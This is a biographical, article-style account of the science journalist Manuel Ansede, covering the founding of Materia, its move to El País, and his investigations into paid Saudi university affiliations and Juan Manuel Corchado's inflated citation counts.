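# Manuel Ansede: Career and Science Reporting at Materia and El País

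## From veterinary medicine to Público, Materia and El País

Manuel Ansede Vázquez (A Coruña, 1979) is a Spanish science journalist who trained as a veterinarian. In 2012 he and six colleagues founded Materia, a science news site that became the science section of the Madrid daily El País in 2014. He has reported for the section since then, writing about research findings and the conduct of researchers. Two of his investigations concern measures used to rank academics and institutions. One examined scientists who named Saudi universities as their main employer, and the other examined the citation record of Juan Manuel Corchado, a professor of artificial intelligence who became rector of the University of Salamanca.

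Ansede has a degree in veterinary medicine from the Complutense University of Madrid. He also has a master's in the journalism and communication of science, technology, the environment and health from Carlos III University, according to eComercio Agrario's *David Centellas y Manuel Ansede, ganadores del VIII Premio de Periodismo Agroalimentario* (2018), a trade-press notice of a food journalism prize. According to the same notice, he worked at the newspaper Público from 2007 to 2012. Patricia Fernández de Lis, who ran the science section at Público and then directed Materia, told the popular science magazine Mètode in 2013 that she did not much mind whether her reporters were scientists, provided they were good journalists. She wanted them to have curiosity and the common sense to tell relevant research from pseudoscience, disguised advertising and press releases.

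### The science section at Público

Público was a left-wing national daily that first appeared in September 2007, so Ansede joined in its first year. Fernández de Lis came to it from El País, where she had covered technology and the internet for more than a decade. Her science section had a staff of seven and filled three to four pages every day, which made it one of the largest in the European press, according to *Patricia Fernández de Lis*, a speaker's biography that the Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias published for a 2015 conference. She told Mètode that the section filled four to six pages. In 2010 its work won Público a special Prisma prize, an award for science popularisation from the Casa de las Ciencias, a science museum in Ansede's home city.

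Fernández de Lis has often argued, with evidence from those years, that newspapers underrate their readers' appetite for science. She told Mètode that two science stories were regularly among the ten most visited articles on Público's website, and that on the day Spain won the football World Cup, an article on a European Space Agency mission came seventh in a list that was otherwise all football. Público had an unusually large science staff, which gave readers interested in science a reason to choose it, so these rankings are weak evidence about the Spanish public at large. They do help explain why the staff later believed they could take their readers with them.

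The future founders of Materia met in this newsroom. Fernández de Lis (2021) recalled in *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios*, her speech accepting a prize for the team, that they had started a column at Público called "La ciencia es la única noticia" (science is the only news). The phrase comes from the American writer Stewart Brand, who held that gossip and political drama repeat themselves while science accumulates and changes the world. The physicist Manuel Lozano Leyva and the writer Carlo Frabetti contributed to the column, and both later sat on Materia's editorial board.

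### Materia as an independent site

Público closed its print edition in February 2012 and kept only its website. The closure left nearly 126 people without work, Maite Fernandez (2013) reported in *Spanish Science Site Materia Builds Audience via Creative Commons*, written for IJNet, a service for journalists. The science staff were among those who lost their jobs. Readers, many of them strangers, then wrote to them because they did not want the section's kind of coverage to disappear, and Fernández de Lis told Mètode that these messages persuaded the group to go on by themselves. They doubted that any other Spanish outlet would give science as much space. The economic crisis was at its height, and according to Fernández de Lis, the big newspapers were moving their remaining staff to politics, the economy and sport, where they all competed with one another, and dropping the specialist coverage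 that set them apart.

Seven people founded Materia: Fernández de Lis, Ansede, Miguel Ángel Criado, Francisco Doménech, Nuño Domínguez, Daniel Mediavilla and Javier Salas. The site opened on 3 July 2012, according to a note that the Spanish sceptics' site escepticos.es posted that day. Fernández de Lis's conference biography gives 3 June, but it dates from three years later, so the note is more reliable.

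Their first office was in central Madrid, in the basement of a building on calle Noviciado owned by an evangelical church. They shared it with a refugee aid centre, whose staff told them that about 2% of asylum applicants could expect a favourable answer. Fernández de Lis joked in her speech that Materia's odds may have been similar, though she added that the founders' situation was nowhere near as hard. A lawyer who helped them set up the company saw that they worked together with a great deal of trust and almost no protocol, and predicted that they would be fighting bitterly within months. A well-known journalist reminded them that such projects usually fail.

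The founders wanted a traditional newsroom. Fernández de Lis told Fernandez that they worked in one room so they could talk constantly about what to select, edit and publish. In a founding statement, they said Materia would not be a collection of freelance pieces without an editorial structure, or a catalogue of gadgets and product launches. Fernández de Lis thought much technology news was commercial information presented as innovation. Articles had to have thorough, specialised sourcing and be understandable to a general reader.

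Materia's most distinctive choice was to give its articles away. It published under a Creative Commons licence that let any outlet reprint a story in full if it credited the source. The founders had planned for this from the start. *Materia, La Web de Noticias de Ciencia*, The Communication Initiative's short description of the site as of September 2012, presents it as an experiment in producing news for republication in Spain, Latin America and the United States. By early 2013, more than 200 publications had reprinted its stories, including El Comercio in Peru, El Observador in Uruguay and 20 Minutos in Spain.

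Fernández de Lis gave Fernandez a civic and a commercial reason for the licence. He said that a country's prosperity depends on its investment in science, and that spreading scientific information is part of that investment. Commercially, reprints earned Materia nothing directly, but they brought mentions and links, and the links raised its position in Google's results. The site still had to find money elsewhere.

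Materia sold advertising but refused it from horoscopes, fad diets, polluting companies and any business the team considered offensive. It also planned to launch tablet and smartphone editions, hold conferences and seek donations from readers, who, Fernández de Lis said, would have to start realising that good journalism costs money. Some of these plans went ahead. escepticos.es' *Encuentros Materia III* announced a public meeting at CaixaForum Madrid, "Salvemos la Ciencia" (let's save science), where editorial advisers and readers would discuss how Spain could keep investing in research during the crisis. According to Fernández de Lis, private patrons also helped without expecting a return. Professional designers helped with the website and logo.

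Materia drew a respectable early audience for a staff of seven. Fernandez reports 185,000 unique users a month in early 2013, 70% of them in Spain and 30% in Latin America, more than 1.5 million page views since the launch, and over 43,000 Twitter followers. These are the site's own figures, and they exclude people who read Materia articles in other newspapers. They therefore probably understate the reach of its journalism, but they are a fairly accurate measure of the audience Materia itself could sell to advertisers.

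A capture of Materia's home page from 13 August 2014 shows the site two years after its launch and shortly before it joined El País (Materia, 2014). Its Twitter following had roughly doubled, to 87,700. The publisher was a limited company, Materia Publicaciones Científicas S.L., still in calle Noviciado. The editorial board included the biologist Miguel Delibes de Castro, the palaeoanthropologist José María Bermúdez de Castro and the philosopher Mario Bunge. The site was still asking its readers for money, with a donations button beside the one for republishing articles and an appeal for patrons further down. The page also advertised a collaboration with OpenMind, a website of the bank BBVA.

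### The move to El País

In September 2014 Materia became associated with El País, and the newspaper made Fernández de Lis its editor in chief for science and technology. Ansede has worked for El País since that year. The 2015 IAC interview *The Severo Ochoa award has given an impulse to excellence in science* describes the move as an agreement between the newspaper and the site and mentions no financial terms. In it, Fernández de Lis described two teams coming together. She said that El País already had respected science writers and that Materia, which she called the most important science website in Spanish, brought its readers and social media following. In her 2021 speech she credited El País with bringing the team a much wider public and giving it trust and freedom from the beginning. Money may well have mattered too, given the appeal for patrons in August 2014, though she did not give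 it as a reason.

El País also made science a section of its own in October 2014; it had been a subsection of the Society pages in the digital edition. *Tratamiento de la información científica en las ediciones digitales de los periódicos*, by López-Pérez and Olvera-Lobo (2015) of the University of Granada, covers the science stories in the digital editions of four Spanish newspapers every December from 2012 to 2014. El País had 33 in 2012, 43 in 2013 and 75 in 2014, a rise of 74.4% from 2013. Its stories about research in Spain went from 10 to 24. Within its foreign coverage, the share about European centres rose from 15.1% to 41.4%, and the share about North American centres fell from 45.5% to 27.5%.

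López-Pérez and Olvera-Lobo suggest that the new section may explain the increase, and the timing fits. But one month a year is a small sample, and 20 Minutos, which also opened a science section in 2014, more than doubled its output too, so having a dedicated section may matter more than who staffs it. The researchers also found that the share of El País stories drawing on a high-impact journal such as *Nature* or *Science* rose in 2014 from about 33% to 45.3%. They regard heavy use of such journals as a symptom of "spoon-fed" journalism, in which the press offices of journals and large institutions in effect choose the news. However, a reporter can start from a paper in *Science* and still do a good deal of independent work, which a count of sources doesn't measure.

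The new section followed the newspaper's general editorial principles and added some features, including "Ciencia en español", which covered the work of Spanish and Latin American researchers, a series of stories about space coordinated by the IAC, and logic puzzles. The Materia name remained in use after the move. When El País launched a series of popular science books in April 2016, it named Materia, "la web de ciencia del periódico", as the coordinator of the contents (El País, 2016).

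### The 2021 prize

In June 2021 the founding team won one of the first CSIC-BBVA Foundation prizes for science communication. CSIC, the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas, is Spain's largest public research organisation, and it had created the programme that year with the bank's foundation. The two prizes, one for journalists and one for researchers who explain science to the public, were worth 40,000 euros each and drew 114 candidacies in total (CSIC, 2021). Five scientists who had become familiar voices during the pandemic shared the researchers' prize.

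The jury honoured Materia for the "extraordinary quality" of its journalism since its foundation and called the team the world reference for science communication in Spanish. It praised the team for combining solid scientific sources with accessible language and for using multimedia formats to reach large audiences. It also singled out a critical approach that goes beyond announcing discoveries, puts them in context and points out the limitations of current science as well as its strengths. The praise for this critical approach carries some weight because it came from CSIC, which a science desk in Madrid can hardly avoid covering and whose own laboratories might one day face the same scrutiny.

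The award was collective: the official brochure, Fundación BBVA's *Premios y Ayudas CSIC*, lists Ansede as one of seven winners, with Fernández de Lis as editor in chief, and the jury's text does not discuss anyone's individual work. The section's greatest popular success was "Un salón, un bar y una clase", an illustrated explanation of how the coronavirus spreads through the air in a living room, a bar and a classroom, which El País published in October 2020. Its readership was more than 12 million, the highest in the newspaper's history at that point, according to CSIC's release. Javier Salas and Mariano Zafra wrote it, without Ansede, and in 2021 they became the first Spanish journalists to win an AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award, according to CASW's *Javier Salas*.

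### How academia keeps count

Understanding Ansede's reporting on the conduct of research requires some knowledge of how academic careers work. Researchers publish their results as papers in journals, and every paper cites the earlier works it relies on. Databases count these citations, and the committees that hire, promote and fund researchers often treat a long list of papers and a high citation count as signs of merit, partly because counting is much quicker than reading. These numbers can be misleading. Researchers normally cite some of their own earlier work, since most research builds on what the same people did before, but an author who adds these self-citations in bulk raises the count even though nobody else has found the work useful. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless studies and sell authorship of them, so their customers gain publications without doing the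 research. Journals and publishers can correct the record by retracting a paper, which means formally withdrawing it after publication. They do this for honest errors as well as for fraud, so a retraction alone does not establish that any particular author cheated.

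## The investigation of paid affiliations with Saudi universities

On 31 March 2023 Ansede reported in El País that the University of Córdoba had suspended the Spanish chemist Rafael Luque without pay for 13 years. *One of the world's most cited scientists, Rafael Luque, suspended without pay* (Ansede, 2023) says that Luque, then 44, had published about 700 studies, 58 of them since January, or one every 37 hours. Most were in green chemistry, which looks for less wasteful ways of making drugs, fuels and other products. He had also worked for King Saud University in Riyadh and the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia (RUDN) in Moscow while holding a full-time, publicly funded post at Córdoba. In April Ansede reported that Saudi universities were offering highly cited scientists abroad money to name the universities as their main employer.

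### Why Córdoba suspended Luque

Luque became a tenured lecturer at Córdoba in November 2017, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 14 de noviembre de 2017, de la Universidad de Córdoba* (2017). Tenured academics in Spain are public servants and need their university's permission to take another job, according to Chemistry World's report on the case. In 2018 he became director of a laboratory at RUDN, and he later took professorships at King Saud and at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China. He said Córdoba had refused him permission because of "irreconcilable differences" with the rector's team. Córdoba confirmed that he no longer worked there but would not say more, citing privacy.

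Accounts differ on why Córdoba suspended Luque. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Author of more than 700 articles suspended for 13 years* treats the offence as a breach of his full-time contract and notes that the sanction amounts in practice to dismissal. *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education* (2023), a report by the Barcelona research consultancy SIRIS Academic, attributes the suspension to incorrect affiliations in his published work. Ansede (2024), in *Dozens of the world's most cited scientists stop falsely claiming to work*, likewise wrote that Córdoba acted after discovering that Luque had falsely declared King Saud to be his main workplace. His outside jobs are the better-supported explanation, since both Luque and Ansede's original report gave it.

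Other scientists began to publicly question the quality of Luque's research at about the same time, though neither version concerns this. On PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers, critics alleged duplicated images, self-plagiarism and excessive self-citation, and said that someone had offered authorship of one of his papers on Telegram. Luque had more than 1,600 co-authors, but fewer than 20 had written 25 or more papers with him. He told Ansede that he did not know all the Iranian co-authors on one study. Antonio Echavarren, president of the Spanish Royal Society of Chemistry, called such output "absurd". Luque acknowledged the criticism and promised to deal with the problems, but when Chemistry World reported on them, journals had not retracted or corrected most of the papers.

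Nick Wise, a Cambridge engineer who looks for fraud in scientific publishing, suspected that Córdoba had used the breach of contract to deal with these concerns quickly. The university did not say whether its integrity committee would examine the papers. The bibliometrician Ángel Delgado Vázquez asked why Luque had been the one to suffer when several other Spanish chemists published at similar rates.

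Luque attributed the suspension to "pure envy". He also told Ansede that he had been using ChatGPT to "polish" his texts. ChatGPT might have saved him some time in early 2023, but it cannot explain his overall productivity, because he published over 100 papers and reviews in 2022 and ChatGPT was only released at the end of that November.

### How one researcher can move a university

Luque also replied that Córdoba would drop 300 places in the Shanghai ranking without him. "They have shot themselves in the foot," he said. His prediction was wrong, but it was based on a real feature of the ranking.

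Clarivate, an analytics company, publishes a yearly list of around 7,000 Highly Cited Researchers, people with several papers among the most cited 1% over the previous decade. Each has a primary affiliation in Clarivate's database and may have secondary ones. The Shanghai ranking, the most influential league table of world universities, uses the number of these researchers at each university as one of its six indicators, counting only primary affiliations. The other five indicators are much harder for a university to influence. For example, a Nobel Prize counts only if the winner works at the university when the prize is awarded. A highly cited researcher, however, can change primary affiliation by editing a database entry. The newly listed university then gets the credit and the real employer loses it, even if the researcher never moves.

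According to SIRIS Academic, a single researcher can raise a university by up to 200 places. The effect is greatest lower down the table, among universities that have few such researchers or none. Luque had named King Saud as his primary affiliation since 2019 and Córdoba as his secondary one, so Córdoba received no credit for him in the ranking. SIRIS estimated that Córdoba stood between 837th and 848th in the world and would have stood between 684th and 690th if he had named it, his real employer, as his primary affiliation. Below the top 100 the ranking publishes only bands, so these positions are calculations. Chemistry World gives different positions, a fall from 616th to 767th, but also a loss of about 150 places. Luque's claim to have put Córdoba in the ranking could have had some basis in 2018, his first year on the list, when Córdoba was still his main affiliation, but by 2023 his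 choice of affiliation was lowering the university's position.

### The practice before 2023

Saudi universities had been paying for affiliations for more than a decade. In Science's *Saudi Universities Offer Cash in Exchange for Academic Prestige* (2011), the reporter Yudhijit Bhattacharjee described an offer of $72,000 a year from King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah to the Harvard astrophysicist Robert Kirshner. Kirshner would supervise a research group and spend a week or two a year on campus, though this was flexible. He had to add the university as a second affiliation on the list of highly cited researchers. Kirshner thought the message was a scam, but more than 60 other scientists had signed similar contracts.

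Some of the recruits saw nothing wrong with the arrangement. Neil Robertson, an emeritus mathematician at Ohio State University, called it "just capitalism", and the Cambridge astronomer Gerry Gilmore compared it to Harvard hiring a prominent researcher. That comparison is weak, because Harvard would expect the researcher to come and work there. Still, these were second affiliations, and the recruits did have part-time contracts with King Abdulaziz University. Surender Jain, who helped the university recruit, acknowledged that a primary goal was to improve its ranking but said it also wanted help starting its own research programmes.

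King Saud University had a similar scheme, the Distinguished Scientist Fellowship Program, whose stated aim was to increase the number of highly cited researchers affiliated with the university. King Saud was outside the top 500 of the Shanghai ranking in 2008 and had reached the 200–300 band by September 2011.

The recruiting continued after the exposure in Science. The Daily Californian (2014) reported that King Abdulaziz University was still asking adjunct professors to update their entries on the list that year. The ranking then stopped counting secondary affiliations, a change that SIRIS Academic dates to 2014 in one report and 2015 in another. *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions*, the longer SIRIS study, shows that the number of listed researchers with a secondary Saudi affiliation fell from 129 in 2014 to 10 in 2020, while the number with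 a primary one rose from 27 in 2014 to 109 in 2022. Once secondary affiliations no longer counted, a foreign scientist could improve a Saudi university's ranking only by naming it as their main employer, which was false for anyone with a full-time job elsewhere.

### The offers and the people who accepted

On 19 April 2023 El País (2023) put Ansede's findings on its front page. Dozens of researchers around the world had falsely named Saudi universities as their main place of work. China had 12 cases and Spain 11.

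The best evidence of payment came from Mira Petrovic, a chemist at the Catalan Institute for Water Research (ICRA) in Girona, who had refused an offer. She showed Ansede a message that a King Saud University professor had sent her in 2019. She would first change her primary affiliation in Clarivate's database, then receive a contract, and once the director of the Distinguished Scientist Fellowship Program had approved it, 70,000 euros would go into her bank account. She would also have to make two visits a year of about three days each. Petrovic was surprised by how direct the offer was, according to El Cronista's *Escándalo en universidades españolas por profesionales que habrían vendido sus investigaciones*. When she looked into it, she found the old report in Science on the same programme.

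Scientists in the Netherlands had received similar offers. King Saud University offered Jan Willem van Groenigen, a soil biologist at Wageningen University, $70,000 a year and another 50,000 euros for research, in a field he did not work in, according to NL Times' *University in Saudi Arabia woos top scientists at Dutch universities* (2023). Like Kirshner, he suspected a trick. His account is independent of Petrovic's and makes it very unlikely that she misunderstood her offer or was the only one approached.

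El País reported that Luque had accepted a Saudi offer, but its front page gave no sum for him, and an offer made to someone else does not show what he received. The CSIC physicist Andrés Castellanos had appeared on Clarivate's list as a King Saud scientist for three years. He told Ansede that the university had required this as a condition of a visiting fellowship with a joint project, and that the money had gone to his research group rather than to him personally.

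Francisco Tomás Barberán, another CSIC researcher, works in Murcia but declared in 2020 that his main workplace was Taif University, near Mecca. He would not explain his contract terms to the newspaper, saying he was giving all his information to CSIC's ethics committee. He also said CSIC had suffered no harm. CSIC later opened disciplinary proceedings against him and stressed that he was entitled to the presumption of innocence. El País reported that the State Research Agency removed him as head of its agricultural sciences area on 13 November 2023, seven months after the false declaration became public. The agency's director thanked him warmly for his work.

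On 20 April, Ansede also reported that a Spanish professor was recruiting scientists for a Saudi university through his own company. GCiencia, a Galician science news site, found that two researchers at a public meat-technology centre had invoiced the alleged intermediary's company. Both had listed King Abdulaziz University as their primary affiliation, but the regional government confirmed that neither had ever had a contract with the university. Invoices are stronger evidence of payment than a database entry, but GCiencia did not report how much the two researchers received.

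### Damià Barceló

Damià Barceló, Petrovic's director at ICRA, was the most prominent person in the April reports. A much-decorated chemist known for measuring pollutants in water, he was also a research professor at CSIC. From 2016 to 2022 he declared King Saud University as his main affiliation.

Barceló denied that anyone had offered him 70,000 euros a year for himself. He told Ansede that King Saud had funded a project on contaminants in Saudi crops irrigated with wastewater, and that he could not collect samples there unless he named the university as his first affiliation. He had not hidden the post. Pittcon's *D.BARCELO-ShortCV* (2023), a curriculum vitae on a conference website, lists the Girona directorship alongside a King Saud chair from 2016 under the Distinguished Scientist Fellowship Program. His reply explains why he might have accepted a Saudi affiliation, but the declaration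 in Clarivate's database that the chair was his main job was still false.

On 27 April ICRA's 14 principal scientists, including Petrovic, asked for Barceló's immediate suspension while the Catalan research integrity committee studied the case. They said they were totally opposed to such practices and that anyone who had engaged in them had acted individually. Barceló did not respond to the newspaper's questions about this. The same day, CSIC's president, Eloísa del Pino, wrote to staff that the organisation had not wanted to rush to judgement and had referred the cases to its ethics committee.

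Ansede had also asked John Ioannidis, a Stanford specialist in research statistics, to look at Barceló's output, which had peaked at 67 studies in 2015. Ioannidis was most struck by the 196 articles Barceló had published in *Science of the Total Environment*, of which he was co-editor-in-chief. Ioannidis said that publishing so much in a journal one edits was very controversial, but warned against penalising productivity itself, since some of the best scientists are also the most productive.

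Ansede returned to that journal on 28 November 2025, in *The fall of a prolific science journal*. Barceló had become its editor in 2012, and its output grew tenfold in a decade, to nearly 10,000 articles a year. Clarivate had removed the journal from its database ten days before the article appeared. The publisher, Elsevier, had retracted dozens of the journal's papers over fraudulent peer review. Ansede reported that some 50 retracted studies were by one Brazilian biologist, whose work had been accepted because of fake reviews signed with the names of real scientists. Barceló had written several papers on microplastics with him, but Elsevier had not retracted those. Elsevier said it was now investigating conflicts of interest more broadly and intended to "fully rehabilitate" the journal. The findings are a serious criticism of how the journal chose its papers, but they are not evidence that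 Barceló arranged the fake reviews.

### The fall in Saudi listings

By December 2024 Ansede was reporting that "the great Saudi university farce" was coming to an end. The number of researchers on Clarivate's list with a primary Saudi affiliation fell from 109 in 2022 to 76 in 2023 and 26 in November 2024, a drop of 76% in two years. Ansede attributed this to the newspaper's reporting. The mathematician Domingo Docampo, who had complained about ranking tricks for years, told him that the worldwide attention had been crucial.

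Clarivate also became much stricter in the same period, excluding 300 people from its list in 2021, 500 in 2022, 1,000 in 2023 and 2,000 in 2024. Ansede wrote that the 2024 figure meant practically one in three apparently highly cited researchers, but with about 7,000 people left on the list, the share is closer to two in nine. Most of this screening targeted conduct other than misstating an employer. Clarivate made the 2023 exclusions over citation gaming and "hyper-publication", according to Boletín SciELO México.

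Saudi universities lost 83 places on the list for at least two reasons. Some researchers corrected their affiliation, and Clarivate excluded others. The totals do not show how many places each reason accounts for. If Clarivate had excluded Saudi-listed scientists at the same rate as everyone else, its checks would explain only a minority of the fall. The true share is probably higher, because some of these scientists published at the kind of pace the new filters were meant to catch.

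The timing suggests that the reporting was the main cause. The Saudi total had quadrupled in eight years, and it fell in the first list after Ansede's articles. Clarivate already knew that many of the affiliations were doubtful. Its 2022 list marked 44 of the Saudi researchers as holding research fellowships rather than main jobs, up from nine in 2021, but the Shanghai ranking counted them anyway. The change in 2023 was that employers acted. Córdoba did so before Ansede wrote about Luque, and SIRIS knew of no earlier university that had taken such a step, so Córdoba deserves some of the credit. But his articles made the practice known to other employers, and scientists with false affiliations now risked losing their jobs. The main response to the 2011 Science report had been a change in the ranking's rules, which the Saudi universities got round.

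The scale of the deception is less certain than the fall. Ansede cited SIRIS Academic's count of 210 researchers from 41 countries who had named a Saudi university first and a foreign institution second between 2014 and 2022. He described all of them as part of the deception, but SIRIS was more careful. It examined 139 of them and found that 49% had switched from a foreign primary affiliation to a Saudi one, while 9% had changed back and forth. The other 42% had named a Saudi university first since joining the list, and SIRIS could not tell whether they really worked there. Some highly cited scientists do, including the Spanish ecologists Carlos Duarte and Fernando Maestre, who had moved to Saudi Arabia to work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and were among the 26 who remained in 2024.

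## The investigation of Juan Manuel Corchado's citation record

On 15 March 2024, Ansede reported in El País that Juan Manuel Corchado, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Salamanca, had inflated his citation count for years. Corchado, then 52, directed the BISITE research group, edited a journal and was running for rector of the university, the oldest in Spain. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic writing, listed about 45,000 citations of his work. He denied fraud, became rector two months later and was still in office in November 2026.

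### The first account, in 2022

Two years before Ansede, the UK-based science reporter Dalmeet Singh Chawla described Corchado's citations for Retraction Watch, an American site that follows misconduct in science. His article, *How critics say a computer scientist in Spain artificially boosted his Google* (2022), drew attention to short conference abstracts with very long reference lists. One, about blockchain and smart cities, had 322 references, 44 of them to Corchado's own papers. Another, for a conference in Wuhan on artificial intelligence in education, had exactly the same list.

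Alberto Martín-Martín, who studies citation data at the University of Granada, calculated that Corchado himself had made about 8,400 of the nearly 39,000 citations to his work, just under 22%. The rate is approximate because Corchado's Google Scholar page did not list all his papers. More than 11,000 citations came from papers on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work, and 9,300 of those came from papers not available anywhere else. One ResearchGate user, Arturo Pérez Pulido, had cited Corchado just under 4,000 times. Singh Chawla could not find any contact details for Pérez Pulido.

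Some of the experts Ansede consulted were not very concerned. Petr Heneberg of Charles University in Prague saw nothing wrong with uploading one's own abstracts. He noted that in Web of Science, a more selective database, only 1,300 of Corchado's 13,656 citations were self-citations, which he thought acceptable. Simone Ragavooloo, a research integrity manager at the British Medical Journal, called the self-citation extensive but hesitated to call it suspicious or harmful. However, a self-citation rate doesn't include citations that an author arranges through other people, and the ResearchGate papers suggested that somebody might have been doing that.

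### How a reference list raises the count

Web of Science and its competitor Scopus take their figures from vetted, peer-reviewed publications. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Citation amplification machine* explains that Google Scholar searches for academic literature wherever it is online. Google Scholar's figures therefore include texts in university repositories and on ResearchGate that perhaps no editor or reviewer has read. Each reference in such a text can add one citation to the work it names, even if the text makes no use of that work.

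Ansede's first example was Corchado's *Covid-19* (2020), which consists of four paragraphs and a hundred references to his own work. It begins with the number of cases inside and outside China in January 2020. Corchado's *Efficient Deployment of DeepTech AI Models in Engineering Solutions* (2020), a two-page abstract of a keynote talk for a conference in Chennai, has 200 such references.

A third text, Corchado's *DeepTech* (2020), also raised the citation count of a journal he edits, *Advances in Distributed Computing and Artificial Intelligence Journal* (ADCAIJ). Written for a lecture at the University of Technology Malaysia, it has more than 150 references to his own papers and another 136 to papers in ADCAIJ. Ansede found the same self-citations in the texts of talks in Spain and Portugal. Corchado gave the Malaysian lecture on 11 November 2020, a week before his talk at the University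 of Minho, *Artificial Intelligence in the development of modern infrastructures* (2020). If Google Scholar indexed all three texts, the same list of 150 papers produced at least 450 citations.

The references often had little to do with the talks. Corchado's *Efficiency and Reliability in Bringing AI into Transport and Smart City Solutions*, a keynote in Madrid in October 2020, lists papers on the pressure in fire extinguishers, the distribution of podcasts and the surface quality of welded aluminium. The abstract does not refer to any of them, and it opens with the same sentences as the Malaysian one.

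Pasting one list of references into many documents is also an efficient way to raise an h-index, a common measure of a researcher's standing. A researcher has an h-index of 50 if 50 of their papers have at least 50 citations each. A single highly cited paper hardly affects it, but each pasted list adds a citation to every paper on it. In principle, 108 documents that all cited the same 108 papers would give the researcher who wrote those papers an h-index of 108, even if nobody else cited them.

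That was Corchado's h-index in March 2024. It had been 33 in 2016, when he had fewer than 4,000 citations, according to Times Higher Education's *Spanish rector ‘created citation factory to boost reputation’* (2024). Soltan's blog post *They’re givin me good citations/Good good good good citations…* (2024) quotes El País's figures for the years between: 4,750 citations in 2017, when he first ran for rector and lost, 15,000 in 2018 and almost 31,000 in 2020. El País dated the inflation from his 2017 defeat. The timing fits, but it is not direct evidence of his motive.

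### What Ansede added

Ansede's second long article, *The seven lies of the AI expert who cited himself*, appeared on 26 April 2024, less than two weeks before the election. He spoke to more than 40 people at Salamanca and other institutions, obtained internal emails and compared the texts of Corchado's talks with one another. El País posted copies of several of these texts so readers could count the references.

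The emails were the most important new evidence. According to Ansede, Corchado and his assistants had for years told people who worked at BISITE to add a ready-made list of references to their studies, citing Corchado's papers and papers from ADCAIJ. Pesquisa FAPESP says El País reported that the list had 20 articles by Corchado and 10 from the journal. Citations like these are harder to spot than self-citations because in a database they look like recognition from other scientists. The emails are better evidence than the interviews, since many of the people Ansede spoke to wanted to talk about Corchado's campaign for rector, and colleagues in a contested election may have their own reasons for speaking.

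Ansede found more researchers who did not seem to exist. The ResearchGate profiles of Juan Rodríguez, A. Pérez and Marcus Ress cited Corchado compulsively. Denika Rout, supposedly of the University of Delhi, had published five conference papers in 2005 with different titles but the same content, including the same 50 citations to Corchado. Some paragraphs were identical in a text by Rout, a text by Pérez Pulido and a chapter of a book by Corchado. The overlap links the texts but does not identify who wrote them. Martín-Martín had warned in 2022 that anyone can copy somebody else's work and upload it to an unmoderated site under another name.

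The article also covered other parts of Corchado's record, of varying seriousness. In 2019 Elsevier retracted a paper on turning colours into music, co-written by Corchado (Navarro-Cáceres, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019). Ansede reported that it had plagiarised a master's thesis, which is serious, though the paper had four authors. Corchado had also edited 31 special issues for the publisher MDPI, and in one of them he published five studies of his own with 20 self-citations. An average of four per study would be unremarkable in most fields. As with Barceló's journal, the more reasonable objection is that an editor published so much of his own work.

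### Corchado's replies

Corchado answered the March article with "Defending the truth", a text on his website. Ansede's April article was largely a rebuttal of it. On 23 April Ansede had sent Corchado copies of the Chennai and Malaysian texts and twice asked for an interview. Corchado read the messages on WhatsApp and did not reply. In the article, Ansede counted seven lies in Corchado's defence, but a false statement is a lie only if it is meant to deceive, and the evidence is much stronger on some points than on others.

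Corchado said that the documents with thousands of self-citations were class exercises on a university website. His explanation is wrong for at least two of them, because the Chennai text is headed "Key Note" and gives the conference's name and dates, and the Malaysian text belongs to a "Distinguished Lecture Series". He may have used other texts in class. The Covid text is labelled an abstract and preprint, and its heading doesn't suggest an exercise, though a teacher could still have set it as one.

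He also said that he had deleted the documents once he realised they were raising his count. According to Ansede, the mass deletion began in March 2024, when the newspaper started asking questions. But Corchado had known of the problem since at least 10 February 2022, when Singh Chawla wrote to him that he was preparing an article about his Google Scholar profile because several documents had "quite a few references to your own work". Corchado claimed that Singh Chawla had not identified himself as a journalist, but the message introduced him as a science reporter writing for Retraction Watch. Corchado also said that he received a great many emails and had paid no attention to this one. Yet when Singh Chawla wrote again, Corchado answered that he had broken his arm and would reply as soon as he could. He ignored two reminders in March 2022.

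The most contested question is who created the false profiles. Corchado accepted that many of them existed and cited him compulsively, but he blamed a former colleague who wanted to "do harm". Three profiles disappeared on 13 March 2024, the day he had agreed to speak to El País by telephone. He said that he and his collaborators had used their knowledge of cybersecurity to remove them because they did not have the passwords. A ResearchGate spokesperson told Ansede that there was no sign the site had been hacked and that only an account's holder can delete it, by logging in.

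ResearchGate's answer counts against Corchado, though not conclusively, because a site may not detect an intruder who has guessed a password. It is harder to explain why he did not report the supposed sabotage in the two years after Singh Chawla asked him about Pérez Pulido in February 2022, while his count kept rising. Ansede did not establish who set up the accounts.

Corchado claimed that the accusations were a political attack to stop him becoming rector. Retraction Watch published its article two years before the election, so the accusations did not begin with his candidacy. However, some of the people who talked to El País in 2024 may well have wanted him to lose. Ansede was therefore too quick to call the claim a lie, although his sources' motives do not change the number of references in the Chennai abstract.

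Finally, Corchado argued that he had no need to cheat on Google Scholar. He said that his figures were also very good in selective databases such as Scopus, which Heneberg's figures partly supported. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, he also said that nobody uses Google Scholar to evaluate researchers in Spain. Martín-Martín largely agreed in 2022, saying that Spanish evaluations relied more on the standing of journals. Ansede replied that the ready-made lists had raised Corchado's figures everywhere, and later that year a large publisher's investigation supported Ansede's claim.

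### An election with one candidate

Ricardo Rivero, the previous rector, was due to stay until the end of 2025 but resigned unexpectedly on 7 March 2024, citing personal reasons. His acting successor, María José Rodríguez Conde, gave the same explanation when she resigned six days later, according to ABC Castilla y León's *La rectora en funciones de la Universidad de Salamanca presenta su renuncia* (2024). Ansede found that Corchado had started campaigning before there was a vacancy. On 27 February the dean of economics had emailed staff an invitation to a meeting at which Corchado would explain "his future candidacy for rector". The email suggests that Corchado expected an early election, but it doesn't suggest that he and Rivero had arranged one.

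Susana Pérez Santos, a professor of applied physics, considered standing against Corchado. She asked the university not to hold the election so soon, and withdrew on 19 March when it refused. Nobody objected to Corchado's candidacy, and the electoral board confirmed it on 18 April, according to the Universidad de Salamanca's *Proclamación definitiva de candidatura a Rector* (2024). His running mate, Bertha Gutiérrez, was president of the university's ethics committee.

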